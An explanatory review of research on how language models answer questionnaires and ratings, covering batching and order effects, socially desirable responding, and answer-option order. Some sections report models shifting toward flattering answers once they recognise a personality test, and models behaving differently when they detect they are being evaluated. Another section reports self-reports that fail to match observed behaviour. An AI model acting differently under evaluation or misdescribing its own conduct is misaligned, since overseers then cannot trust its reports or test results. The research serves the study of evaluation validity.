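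Different patterns of instability can produce the same flip rate. A rate of 13% could mean that every item is slightly unstable, with a 0.93 or 0.07 probability of a yes, or that 26% of the items are equally likely to get a yes or a no and the rest never change. In the harm and grading tasks, between a quarter and a half of the items received at least one yes and one no over six batches, so the instability extended beyond a handful of ambiguous cases.

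To explain how weak influences produce this many flips, Xie and Alanwar assume that the model has an unseen score for each item and says yes when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores vary mostly because the items differ, and partly because the context pushes each score up or down. Let D be the share of the total variance that comes from the context. An item's scores in two independent batches then have a correlation of 1 − D. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, the flip rate is

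flip rate = arccos(1 − D)/π ≈ √(2D)/π

For D = 0.01 this gives √0.02/3.14, or 4.5%. For D = 0.10 it gives about 14%.

The first case shows where the square root comes from. If the context contributes 1% of the variance, it contributes 10% of the standard deviation, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. An item's scores in two batches then differ by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, and a decision flips when the threshold falls between them. Near the median, a gap of 0.01 standard deviations contains about 0.4% of the items, so a gap of 0.11 flips about 4.5% of decisions. Fewer items lie close to a threshold in a thinner part of the distribution. At a threshold that only 16% of items exceed, the same influence flips 2.7% of decisions.

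Under this model, AUROC falls roughly in proportion to the context's share of the variance, while flips rise with the square root of that share. A context effect can therefore flip many decisions while barely changing AUROC. Cutting the context's share to a quarter of its original value only halves the flips.

The model simplifies by assuming that context matters equally for all items, but it predicted patterns that Xie and Alanwar had not used to fit it. Its predictions of the share of items that would get mixed decisions over six batches were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

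### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things at once for an item: which other items share the prompt (its membership), its own place in the list (its slot), and the order in which the other items appear. Xie and Alanwar separated the three by changing only some of them at a time. The flip rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What changes | Hypothetical flip rate |
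|---|---|
| Order of the other items | 10% |
| Order and slot | 14% |
| Order and membership | 13% |
| Order, slot and membership | 15% |

Order alone accounts for 10 of the 15 points. Adding membership to order and slot raises the rate from 14% to 15%, an effect of 1 point. Adding slot to order and membership raises it from 13% to 15%, an effect of 2 points. The remaining 2 points come from an interaction, meaning an item's slot matters more beside some neighbors than beside others.

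In the harm and grading tasks, order accounted for the largest share of the difference between two random batches, 42 to 69% on the scale of the unseen scores. Slot accounted for 9 to 32%. The most precise estimate for membership was 11 to 22%, from runs in which the models rated each batch in nine orders.

Because a personality inventory always contains the same items, any influence they have on each other regardless of order is the same in every run. Shuffling the items between runs shows how much order and slot matter, but researchers can detect this constant influence only by asking the items in smaller groups or alone.

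### How neighbors influence an answer

Xie and Alanwar tested separately how much a model's rating of an item is influenced by the texts of neighboring items (the text channel) and by the model's earlier verdicts on them (the verdict channel). They stopped the model just before it rated the target item, edited the preceding text, and read the probabilities of the possible ratings.

Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7 to 23% of the decisions on harm and grading. Replacing the texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26%, so verdicts and texts both affect decisions, about equally. Replacing both changed 9 to 22%, far less than the sum of the separate effects. One reason is that pairing verdicts with the wrong texts also disturbs the model's decisions, and it often left the model less certain than either batch with matching texts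 and verdicts did.

The content of the verdicts matters as well as their presence. Lowering every earlier rating by one level changed 8 to 54% of decisions, while inserting the ratings the model gave the same neighbors when it judged each one alone changed only 2 to 12%. Reordering an item's neighbors changed 4% of decisions in the first slot and about 10 to 12% in the later slots tested. The first slot's greater stability fits the verdict channel, because the model has written no verdicts when it reaches the first item.

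An earlier verdict can therefore shift a later one inside a single response, as Armstrong's edits showed across the turns of a conversation.

### Voting leaves more than half of the flips

Having the model rate the same batch in several orders and taking the majority decision on each item, a method known as BatchPrompt, removes only some of the flips. Xie and Alanwar tested it by comparing majority decisions from two random batchings. With three orders per batch, 71 to 76% of the original flips remained, compared with 60 to 69% with five and 52 to 60% with nine. Using nine orders takes nine times as many model calls as using one.

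Some flips remain after a majority vote over nine orders partly because all nine orders of a batch contain the same neighbors, so the vote doesn't remove their shared influence. But the researchers' model implies that 42 to 45% of the flips would remain even if batch membership had no effect, because majority votes reduce flips least for the items that flip most. An item that gets a yes in 90% of random orders has a flip rate of 18% with one order and about 0.2% with a majority of nine. For an item that gets a yes in 60% of orders, nine votes lower the rate only from 48% to 39%.

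Voting across different batches also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but it doesn't fully recover the single-item answers. One random batch disagreed with single-item ratings on 16.0% of the harm and grading decisions, averaged over models and tasks, and the majority vote of fifteen random batches still disagreed on 12.6%. Batching therefore both adds noise and shifts many items in a consistent direction, and voting over batched answers cannot undo that shift.

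Asking about an item alone guarantees that other items did not influence the answer, but not that the answer is correct. After adjusting for the overall level of the answers, Xie and Alanwar found that a single-item answer disagreed with the majority of batches about as often as an answer from one more batch did (10.4% against 11.0%). When the single-item answer differed from the majority of fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of ten combinations of model and task. Batching also raised AUROC for harm by 0.011 to 0.057 in the four larger models, because those models had given many comments the same rating when each was presented alone.

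Xie and Alanwar studied judgments of outside material, for which human labels provide a standard. Personality items are about the model itself, and no study has shown that answers to them change between single items and batches at the same rate. The models were also small by current standards, and they tested no leading commercial model with this design. Larger models were not reliably more consistent within the range they tested. In the Qwen3 family, 12.0% of decisions differed between single items and batches at 14 billion parameters, and 17.0% differed at 32 billion.

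### Questionnaires in one prompt

There is less direct evidence on questionnaires. *Beyond BFI* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that scores on the Big Five Inventory, a common personality test, shifted substantially with the number of questions per prompt. Including the conversation history also shifted the scores. The paper reports these results in a chart without significance tests, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

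The same paper reports firmer numbers for a different instrument. Ma and colleagues asked models whether each of 5,000 everyday nouns and verbs suggested "comedy" or "tragedy". Each model went through the list twice, in shuffled order, and its pessimism score was the share of words it called "tragedy" both times. The team varied the number of words per prompt.

| Words per prompt | GPT-4o: pessimism | Llama 3.1 70B: pessimism |
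|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 32.8% |
| 30 | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| 50 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| 100 | 23.9% | 24.5% |

Pessimism fell at every step in both models as batches grew, by 7 points in one and 11 in the other. Ma and colleagues describe the variations as minor, but the two models differed by only 3 points at the standard setting of 30 words. Inconsistent answers count as neutral, so less consistent answering in large batches could explain some of the fall. It cannot explain all of it, because Llama's optimism score rose from 41.6% to 49.2% over the same range. Salecha and colleagues report a comparable drift toward socially desirable answers in personality inventories as more items share a prompt.

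Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran the most recent test with current models in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had models answer as employees of Lithuanian businesses, using profiles of real people who had filled in the same 68 items about their work. The main format put all 68 items in one request. For five models and 30 profiles, they also split the items into three requests (roughly one per questionnaire) or twelve (one per subscale), repeating the profile at the start of each request.

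They calculated an effect size for each subscale by dividing the average change from the one-request format by the standard deviation of the changes across the 30 simulated employees. The table gives the average of the absolute effect sizes over the twelve subscales.

| Model | Three requests | Twelve requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
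| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Even two runs in the same format would differ somewhat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė put this noise at about 0.09 for 100 profiles. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it should be about 0.16 for 30 profiles. The effects for three requests are roughly one and a half to two times the noise, and only Llama and DeepSeek show a much larger effect with twelve. Llama's 1.26 is measured in standard deviations of the changes, not in points on the scale, so it can be large even when each profile moves only slightly, provided nearly all of them move by the same amount.

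The researchers conclude that twelve separate requests make the simulated person less consistent, and they keep the single request as their main format. Their comparison shows that the answers differ but not in which direction, so it cannot show which format comes closer to the real employees. All three formats also kept each subscale together in one request, so none was fully single-item.

### Joint and separate questions about one text

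In the grading experiments, a battery applied one question to many texts. Researchers also use batteries to ask many questions about one text, for example to rate a business plan for novelty, clarity and chance of success. This is closer to a self-report questionnaire, in which all the items concern the same subject.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that a rating on one criterion can affect the next. Psychologists call this a halo effect in human raters, where a good impression on one dimension raises the ratings on the others. To check for it, the paper recommends rating the same texts both with all criteria in one prompt and with a separate prompt for each, then comparing the results. It also recommends changing the order of the criteria.

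Answers to items in the same prompt should sometimes depend on each other. If a model has to divide 100% between several categories, each number must depend on the others, and separate prompts would produce numbers that don't add up to 100%. Camuffo and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state in advance which criteria should be independent. A difference between joint and separate ratings is evidence of spillover only for those criteria. The items in a personality inventory should be independent, because the standard scoring treats each one as a separate piece of evidence about a trait.

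### When batteries match people better

The best argument for batteries comes from studies that use models to simulate survey respondents. Kreutner and colleagues gave ten models the profiles of 7,530 participants in an American election survey and had the models rate 16 social groups from 0 (cool) to 100 (warm). They compared the simulated answers with the real ones using mean absolute error and Wasserstein distance. Mean absolute error is the average gap between a simulated person's answer and the real person's. Wasserstein distance is the average number of points the simulated answers of a subpopulation, such as conservative white women, would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones.

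| Model | Single-item | Sequential | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.2 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.2 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.2 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.6 |

The table shows Wasserstein distances (lower is better) for six of the ten models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the team's reference model, a battery matched the subpopulations about 8% better than single items did. Across all ten models, a battery was the best format for five, sequential administration for four and single items for one. Single items were the worst of the three formats for eight models.

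The battery reproduced the range of opinion within a group better than single items did, but it predicted individuals' opinions only slightly better. The reference model's mean absolute error for individuals was 17.7 points with a battery and 17.9 with single items. The battery may have helped because a model that sees all 16 groups at once can place them relative to one another, as a person would, but the study did not test this.

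Kreutner and colleagues recommend batteries as the default for questionnaires with long profiles, provided that researchers first check that the model does no worse with them. Speed is one of their main reasons. The whole run with the reference model took about an hour and a half as a battery, over three hours with single items and nine and a half hours in sequence.

*SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts related questions together on purpose. It uses a model to predict a person's answers to some survey questions from their profile and their known answers to others. It sorts the questions into batches by topic and puts the easier ones first, so that the model can use its earlier predictions when making later ones. For instance, predicting that a person is very religious should help the model predict their view of same-sex marriage.

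The method was more accurate than asking one question per prompt in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and amount of background information. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and one known answer per question, accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 50.5% to 55.1%. The method also used 58% fewer prompt tokens on average.

These gains do not isolate the benefit of seeing earlier predictions, because batching also showed the model more of the person's known answers. A prompt with one question included one to three known answers, while a batch included the combined set for all its questions, which could be many times more. Batching questions at random lowered accuracy more than any other change the team tested, but it both separated related questions and made the shared background less relevant. A fair test would give single questions the same large set of known answers.

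### Why coherence can help a simulation and mislead a measurement

A simulated respondent's answers should be related to each other as a real person's are. Suppose half of a group of people with identical profiles are religious, and same-sex marriage is supported by 20% of the religious people and 80% of the others, so half of the group supports it overall. A model that has learned these percentages but answers each question in a fresh context will make half of the simulated people religious and half of them supporters. Because it can't connect the two answers, 25% will be religious supporters instead of the correct 10%. In a battery, the model can answer "religious" first and then give support a probability of 20%, which produces the correct figure.

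In that example, the first answer settles a fact about an imaginary person that the profile left open. When researchers measure the model itself, there is no such person, and the first answer may be little more than a random draw. Suppose a model answers ten yes/no items about taking risks and has a 50% chance of saying yes to each when asked separately. Its score will usually land between 20% and 80%, and repeated runs will average 50%. If the model instead repeats its first answer throughout a battery, every run gives a score of 0% or 100%. The ten answers then contain no more information than one, but a researcher who ran the battery once would take their perfect agreement as proof that the model is strongly disposed to be reckless or timid.

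Carry-over that makes answers differ causes the opposite error. If each yes makes the next yes less likely, scores cluster near 50%, and a model with strong but varied reactions looks moderate. In both cases, the agreement between items reflects how the model responds to its own earlier answers as well as what it tends to do.

Even when simulating people, models can give answers that are too consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether subscales that should measure different things, such as two aspects of work performance, were distinguishable. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales failed a standard criterion based on the correlations between items in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees' answers. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency that straightlining can inflate in people, was higher in the models than in the employees in 79% of comparisons.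 The researchers suggest that a model turns a profile into a general impression, such as "hardworking", and applies it to everything. They computed these figures only for the single request, so it is unclear whether the battery format is responsible.

### Do models straightline?

The Lithuanian study comes closest to measuring straightlining in models, and it found a milder pattern. The standard deviation of a simulated employee's answers across the 68 items averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the real employees. The models chose the endpoints of the scales 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often.

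These answers varied less than human ones, but the models were not straightlining, or giving the same answer to every item. The study included reversed items, on which a model that responds to the content should reverse its answer. In all 31 models tested for this, answers to reversed items correlated negatively with answers to the others.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also suggest that a model may settle on a number early in a response, such as 4 for any positive statement, and then reuse it for similarly worded items. This would be partial straightlining, though not necessarily to save effort. The hypothesis is untested because they did not report the spread of answers separately for one, three and twelve requests. The narrow spread could just as easily come from the way models play an average employee in any format. A test would present the same items, some of them reversed, both in a battery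 and one at a time. If only the battery produced repeated numbers and weaker reversals, the format would be the cause.

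## How a group of items reveals the test and shifts answers toward the desirable

A group of items can also change a model's answers by revealing what the questionnaire measures. Someone who asks whether you get stressed easily might be a worried friend, but if they go on to ask whether you make friends easily and finish your chores on time, you will probably guess that it is a personality test. You may then start answering as a calm, sociable and reliable person would. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, which means giving answers that look good instead of answers that describe you.

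Some researchers think language models do something similar. In their account, a model can infer the purpose of the questions from several items together but not from one, and it then gives more socially desirable answers. The model need not be hiding anything, because its training may make agreeable self-descriptions more likely in a context that looks like a personality test.

### Twenty personality items at a time

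The main evidence for this account comes from models that are several generations old. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item Big Five personality inventory. They put 1 to 20 items in each prompt and ran each prompt in a fresh session. People generally consider it good to score high on four of the traits and low on the fifth, neuroticism, which covers worry and sensitivity to stress. The table gives GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

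| Trait (desirable direction) | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (high) | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness (high) | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion (high) | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness (high) | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism (low) | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. A shift that large would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. The other seven models shifted too, by 0.18 to 0.98 standard deviations when the batch grew from 1 item to 10. Newer models tended to shift more than their predecessors. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 compared with 0.18 for Llama 2, and GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 compared with 0.48 for GPT-3.5.

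Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell where the items came from. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers then shifted about as much with just one item per prompt as they did with five unlabeled items.

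The shift hardly changed when the researchers paraphrased the items, varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2, or shuffled the items completely or only within each trait. These checks used average scores, so item order could still affect individual answers in ways that cancel out in the average.

Reversing the items made the largest difference. When Salecha and colleagues negated statements so that agreeing always meant having less of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38. The shift was 0.76 when agreeing always meant having more of the trait. They conclude that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, cannot fully explain the shift.

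Acquiescence is also a poor explanation for why the shift halved. If acquiescence had enlarged the shift for positive statements and reduced it for reversed ones, the standard inventory, which mixes the two, should have produced a shift about halfway between them, near 0.57. But it produced the largest shift of the three. Perhaps GPT-4 handled negated statements less consistently, or identified the desirable answer less reliably.

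### Is recognition the cause?

Recognition and desirable answers both increase with the number of items, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The recognition test measures whether a model can identify the survey when asked, which may not affect its answers when nobody asks. Models that recognize the survey more often also don't always shift more. Claude 3 recognized the survey more than 90% of the time, yet its smaller version shifted by only 0.29 standard deviations, less than GPT-3.5, which recognized the survey less than half the time.

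Adding items changes how recognizable a test is, but it also lengthens the prompt, puts the items on a shared scale, and adds the model's earlier answers to the context. Answers can become more positive in larger batches even when the task doesn't involve self-description, as in the word-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues.

GPT-4's scores could also reflect a shift from neutral answers to committed ones. With one item per prompt, its scores averaged 0.27 points from the midpoint of 3, and four of the five were already on the desirable side. With 20 items, they averaged 1.08 points from the midpoint, all on the desirable side. The model may have answered single items neutrally, as an assistant without a personality, and described a definite character only when given a whole questionnaire. Because that character was desirable on every trait, the average scores cannot distinguish this explanation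 from social desirability bias. The proportion of neutral answers at each batch size would help distinguish them.

The labeled prompt is the best evidence for recognition, because it identified the test without adding items. But the label also implies that the model is supposed to have a personality, so the label could produce committed answers for the same reason a long questionnaire does. Even if the label works through recognition, a larger batch may work differently.

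A better test would put one personality item among nineteen unrelated items that use the same 1-to-5 scale, such as ratings of how heavy objects are. The prompt would be as long and contain as many earlier answers as in the original experiment, but it would not look like a personality test. If the answer to the personality item still became more desirable, recognition could not be the main cause. Researchers could also label every prompt as a personality survey and vary the batch size. If recognition is the only cause, the extra items should then make no difference.

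### Desirable answers to a single item

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the batch-size experiment on models from 2025 and 2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested batch size on current models, but their test does not show whether the models' answers became more or less desirable. Other recent studies show that desirability affects answers even when a model sees one item at a time.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires in this way, on topics from personality to well-being. They then looked for the single score per model that best summarized the differences between models. This score accounted for 47.1% of the variation across all the questionnaires. If the questionnaires had measured 45 unrelated traits, one score could not have accounted for nearly that much.

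To find out what this score reflects, three raters judged 289 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end of the score tended to agree more with socially desirable statements, and those at the other end with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations. Desirability had the stronger association (−0.41 against 0.23 in standardized units). The score also had an absolute correlation of .91 with answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use to detect desirable responding. However, the six properties that the raters judged explained only 22% of the differences in how items track the score.

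A single item can also be less ambiguous than the proposed mechanism assumes. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed models one item and the definition of one trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed matches and false ones. The models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on four standard questionnaires but only 0.09 on realistic user requests paired with replies, even though human ratings had linked those replies to the same traits and values. A trait or value is easier to recognize in a statement such as "has a forgiving nature", which practically names agreeableness, than in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing.

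Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the share of variation in answers that depended on which trait an item measured fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. In a questionnaire about values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, and it fell in only five of the eight models. Some of the change may have come from making the items more extreme, since keeping a conversation going after everyone else has finished goes further than being talkative.

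A comparison of four models before and after instruction tuning avoids part of this problem. Tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% for the original items about values but left it at 45% for the rewritten ones. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a model how to answer items whose purpose it can recognize. But four pairs is a small sample, and Song and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind for personality.

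Models may give desirable answers even when they don't recognize a questionnaire. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on vignettes, short descriptions in which researchers vary several characteristics of a person at once. Vignettes reduce socially desirable responding in people because they obscure which characteristic the study is about. In one German experiment, participants imagined being a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than cisgender men, while the six instruction-tuned models rated trans women the same or up to 0.15 points higher.

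The same models still gave stereotyped answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Weeber and colleagues therefore think that words such as "trans" trigger favorable answers that the models learned in training, whether or not the question looks like a test. Their comparison of models before and after tuning supports this only in part. In the largest Llama model, the rating of trans women rose from 0.18 points below that of cisgender men before tuning to 0.05 points above it after. In the Mistral model, the rating of trans women was higher both before tuning, by 0.17 points, and after, by 0.15.

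The setting described in a prompt can also affect models differently from people. *GenPT* (2026) found that questionnaire answers about suicidal thoughts shifted toward the healthy end when the prompt described a job interview, and also when it described a confidential counseling room and asked for honesty. In studies of people, the counseling setting encourages respondents to disclose distress. The models may have been responding more to the sensitive topic than to the audience.

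### Pairing statements of equal desirability

If a desirable answer is always available, a model can choose it on every item. Forced-choice questionnaires are meant to prevent this by asking which of two statements describes the respondent better. But if one statement is more flattering, the respondent can still choose it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) therefore builds a Big Five questionnaire from pairs of equally desirable statements.

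GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each of an initial set of 98 personality statements was, from 1 to 9. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the final score was the average. As a check, both models also rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at .95.

An optimization program then selected 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each combination of two traits had to appear three times. Within those limits, the program first made the largest difference in desirability as small as possible, then reduced the differences overall. The largest remaining difference was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. These are three of the pairs:

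| Left statement | Desirability | Right statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others. | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure. | 9.00 |
| Am the life of the party. | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy. | 6.45 |
| Don't put my mind on the task at hand. | 1.65 | Often feel blue. | 1.63 |

The respondent answers each pair on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). Simply adding up these choices would make it impossible to score high on every trait, because every point for one trait comes at the expense of another. Okada and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the traits from the comparisons instead. In this model, each statement has an appeal equal to its strength as an indicator multiplied by the respondent's trait score, with a minus sign if the statement expresses the opposite of the trait. The answer then depends on

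(appeal of the right statement − appeal of the left statement) / √2

To measure bias, the researchers had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented people with assigned personalities. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average change between the two sets of answers by the standard deviation of the changes. With ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted in the desirable direction by a statistically significant amount. With the matched pairs, only four shifted significantly.

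The formula explains much of this reduction. Suppose both statements in the first pair have a strength of 1, and a character scores 0.5 on agreeableness and 1.0 on calmness. The difference in appeal is 0.5. If the model answers more favorably and raises both scores by 1, the difference is still 0.5, so the answer stays the same. With ordinary ratings, both answers would rise. In all 30 pairs, the statements either both express the desirable end of their traits or both express the undesirable end, so a general shift toward favorable answers largely cancels out.

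The same property makes it hard to measure a character who really is agreeable, diligent and calm. If two characters differ by the same amount on every trait, they will give nearly the same answers to the pairs, and only differences in the strength of the statements can distinguish them. The matched pairs generally recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than ratings did, although for most models the correlation between assigned and estimated traits was still at least .50. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

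Matched pairs are therefore better for finding which traits stand out within a profile than for measuring how desirable the profile is overall. The experiment tested resistance to an explicit instruction to look good, with models playing assigned characters. It did not vary the number of items per prompt, so it is still unknown whether the pairs would remove the shift that Salecha and colleagues found.

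### When a prompt looks like a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. Recognizing a personality questionnaire is a special case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because its responses mentioned being tested too often. To detect recognition that a model's responses don't state, researchers usually train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. Such probes worked better than chance in all six models in the 2026 paper.

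A successful probe does not show that the model has recognized a test, because test prompts often have numbered options and a fixed layout, while users tend to write casually. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by writing both tests and ordinary requests in both benchmark and casual formats. The ordinary requests came from real conversations with chatbots, and a second model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. Devbunova trained a standard probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests, and a second probe on all four kinds of prompt.

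| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe: classified as a test | Probe trained on all four kinds: classified as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue from a test dataset | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

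Devbunova concludes that the second probe detected the purpose of the prompts. But all the casual test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead. The experiment used one Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that what models say depends on format in a similar way. They asked 37 open models whether transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best result was 0.622, and two models that had done fairly well on the transcripts fell to chance, about 0.5. Instruction tuning improved detection on the transcripts by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with an improvement of about 0.07.

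Larger models may rely less on format to recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models to decide whether a prompt was a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details such as invented names. In models with about 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned the likely intention behind the prompt or the model's memory of a known benchmark.

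These explanations are weaker evidence than Devbunova's design because a model can give a sophisticated reason for a decision that depended on layout. Nayan and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and still found that most did poorly when format and purpose no longer matched. A shift from relying on format to relying on context is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it for today's leading models, which are far larger.

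A model that detects a test may not change its behavior in a predictable direction. When Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests saying that a grader would assess the response, the models' average compliance rate fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. But a sentence saying that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If detecting a test were the only reason the models complied less, the second sentence should not have had a similar effect. Both sentences may instead have made the request seem more serious.

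*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) also reports that explicit statements about being evaluated affected different models differently, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found that test-like wording made one model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, with little consistent gain in accuracy. These results are a reason to measure how a test cue affects each kind of answer, instead of assuming that every cue makes a model behave better.

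### Clues that remain when items are alone

Single-item administration removes the clue that comes from grouping but leaves the clues in the item's wording, the answer scale and the instruction. "Rate from 1 to 5 how well this describes you: I worry about things" looks like part of a questionnaire even without a second statement. Plisiecki and colleagues also sent each item with the questionnaire's original instructions, as is standard, so a model could identify the test from the instructions alone.

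Because of these remaining clues, a small batch effect does not necessarily mean a small bias. Suppose that a model's answers would average 3.0 if it did not know what the items measured and 4.2 if it did. An older model that recognizes the questionnaire only in a batch might go from 3.0 with one item to 4.2 with twenty. A newer model that recognizes it from a single statement would score 4.2 in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the effect of batch size would call the newer model unbiased, even though its answers were shifted by the full 1.2 points with one item and with twenty.

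Rewording the items, as Song and colleagues did, can reveal a bias that changing the batch size misses. If less obvious wording lowers a score while the number of items stays the same, the original wording may have helped raise it. The researcher would also need evidence that the new items measure the same trait, for example from people who answered both versions.

Asking items singly also doesn't ensure that a model describes itself accurately. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that language models actually have, such as refusing harmless requests, and asked each one 30 times in fresh conversations. The scores were highly consistent, but their correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior averaged only .09. For caution, the correlation was −.14, although the human ratings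 were most reliable for that trait. Contreras suggests that training may lead models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are, which would affect every item however the researcher groups it.

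## Answer options: their order, their labels and whether they are shown at all

Even when a researcher asks a single item in a fresh context, the prompt usually lists the possible answers, and that list can change the model's answer. Researchers vary the list in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an item asks how important family is, with answers numbered from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). Reversing the order puts "not at all important" at the top. Changing the labels replaces the numbers with letters, or reorders them, but leaves the answers in place. Removing the options leaves only the question, so the model answers in its own words and the researcher has to interpret the response.

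"Reversing the scale" can mean two things. Take a four-point scale that lists "very important" first, as option 1. If the numbers move with the options, the list runs 4, 3, 2, 1 down the page and only each option's position changes. If the numbers stay in place, "very important" moves to the bottom and its number changes from 1 to 4, so a shift in the model's answers could come from the position, the number or both.

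### Primacy and recency in people

A primacy effect makes an option more popular when it comes at the beginning of the list, and a recency effect makes it more popular at the end. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed that the direction depends on whether people read the options or hear them.

People who read a list tend to think hardest about the first few options and judge the rest against them. Thoughts about the early options also leave less attention for the later ones, and people who are satisficing may stop at the first acceptable answer. All of this favors the early options (primacy). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the previous one, and the longest pause comes after the last. The last options are also the freshest in memory, so Krosnick and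 Alwin expected people to favor them (recency).

They tested the prediction for written lists in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Respondents saw a card with 13 qualities and chose the three most desirable in a child. The card listed the qualities in the standard order for 905 people and in reverse for 446.

| Quality | Place on the card: standard, reversed | Chosen: standard order | Chosen: reversed order |
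|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st, 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd, 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th, 9th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th, 3rd | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th, 1st | 6.5% | 16.4% |

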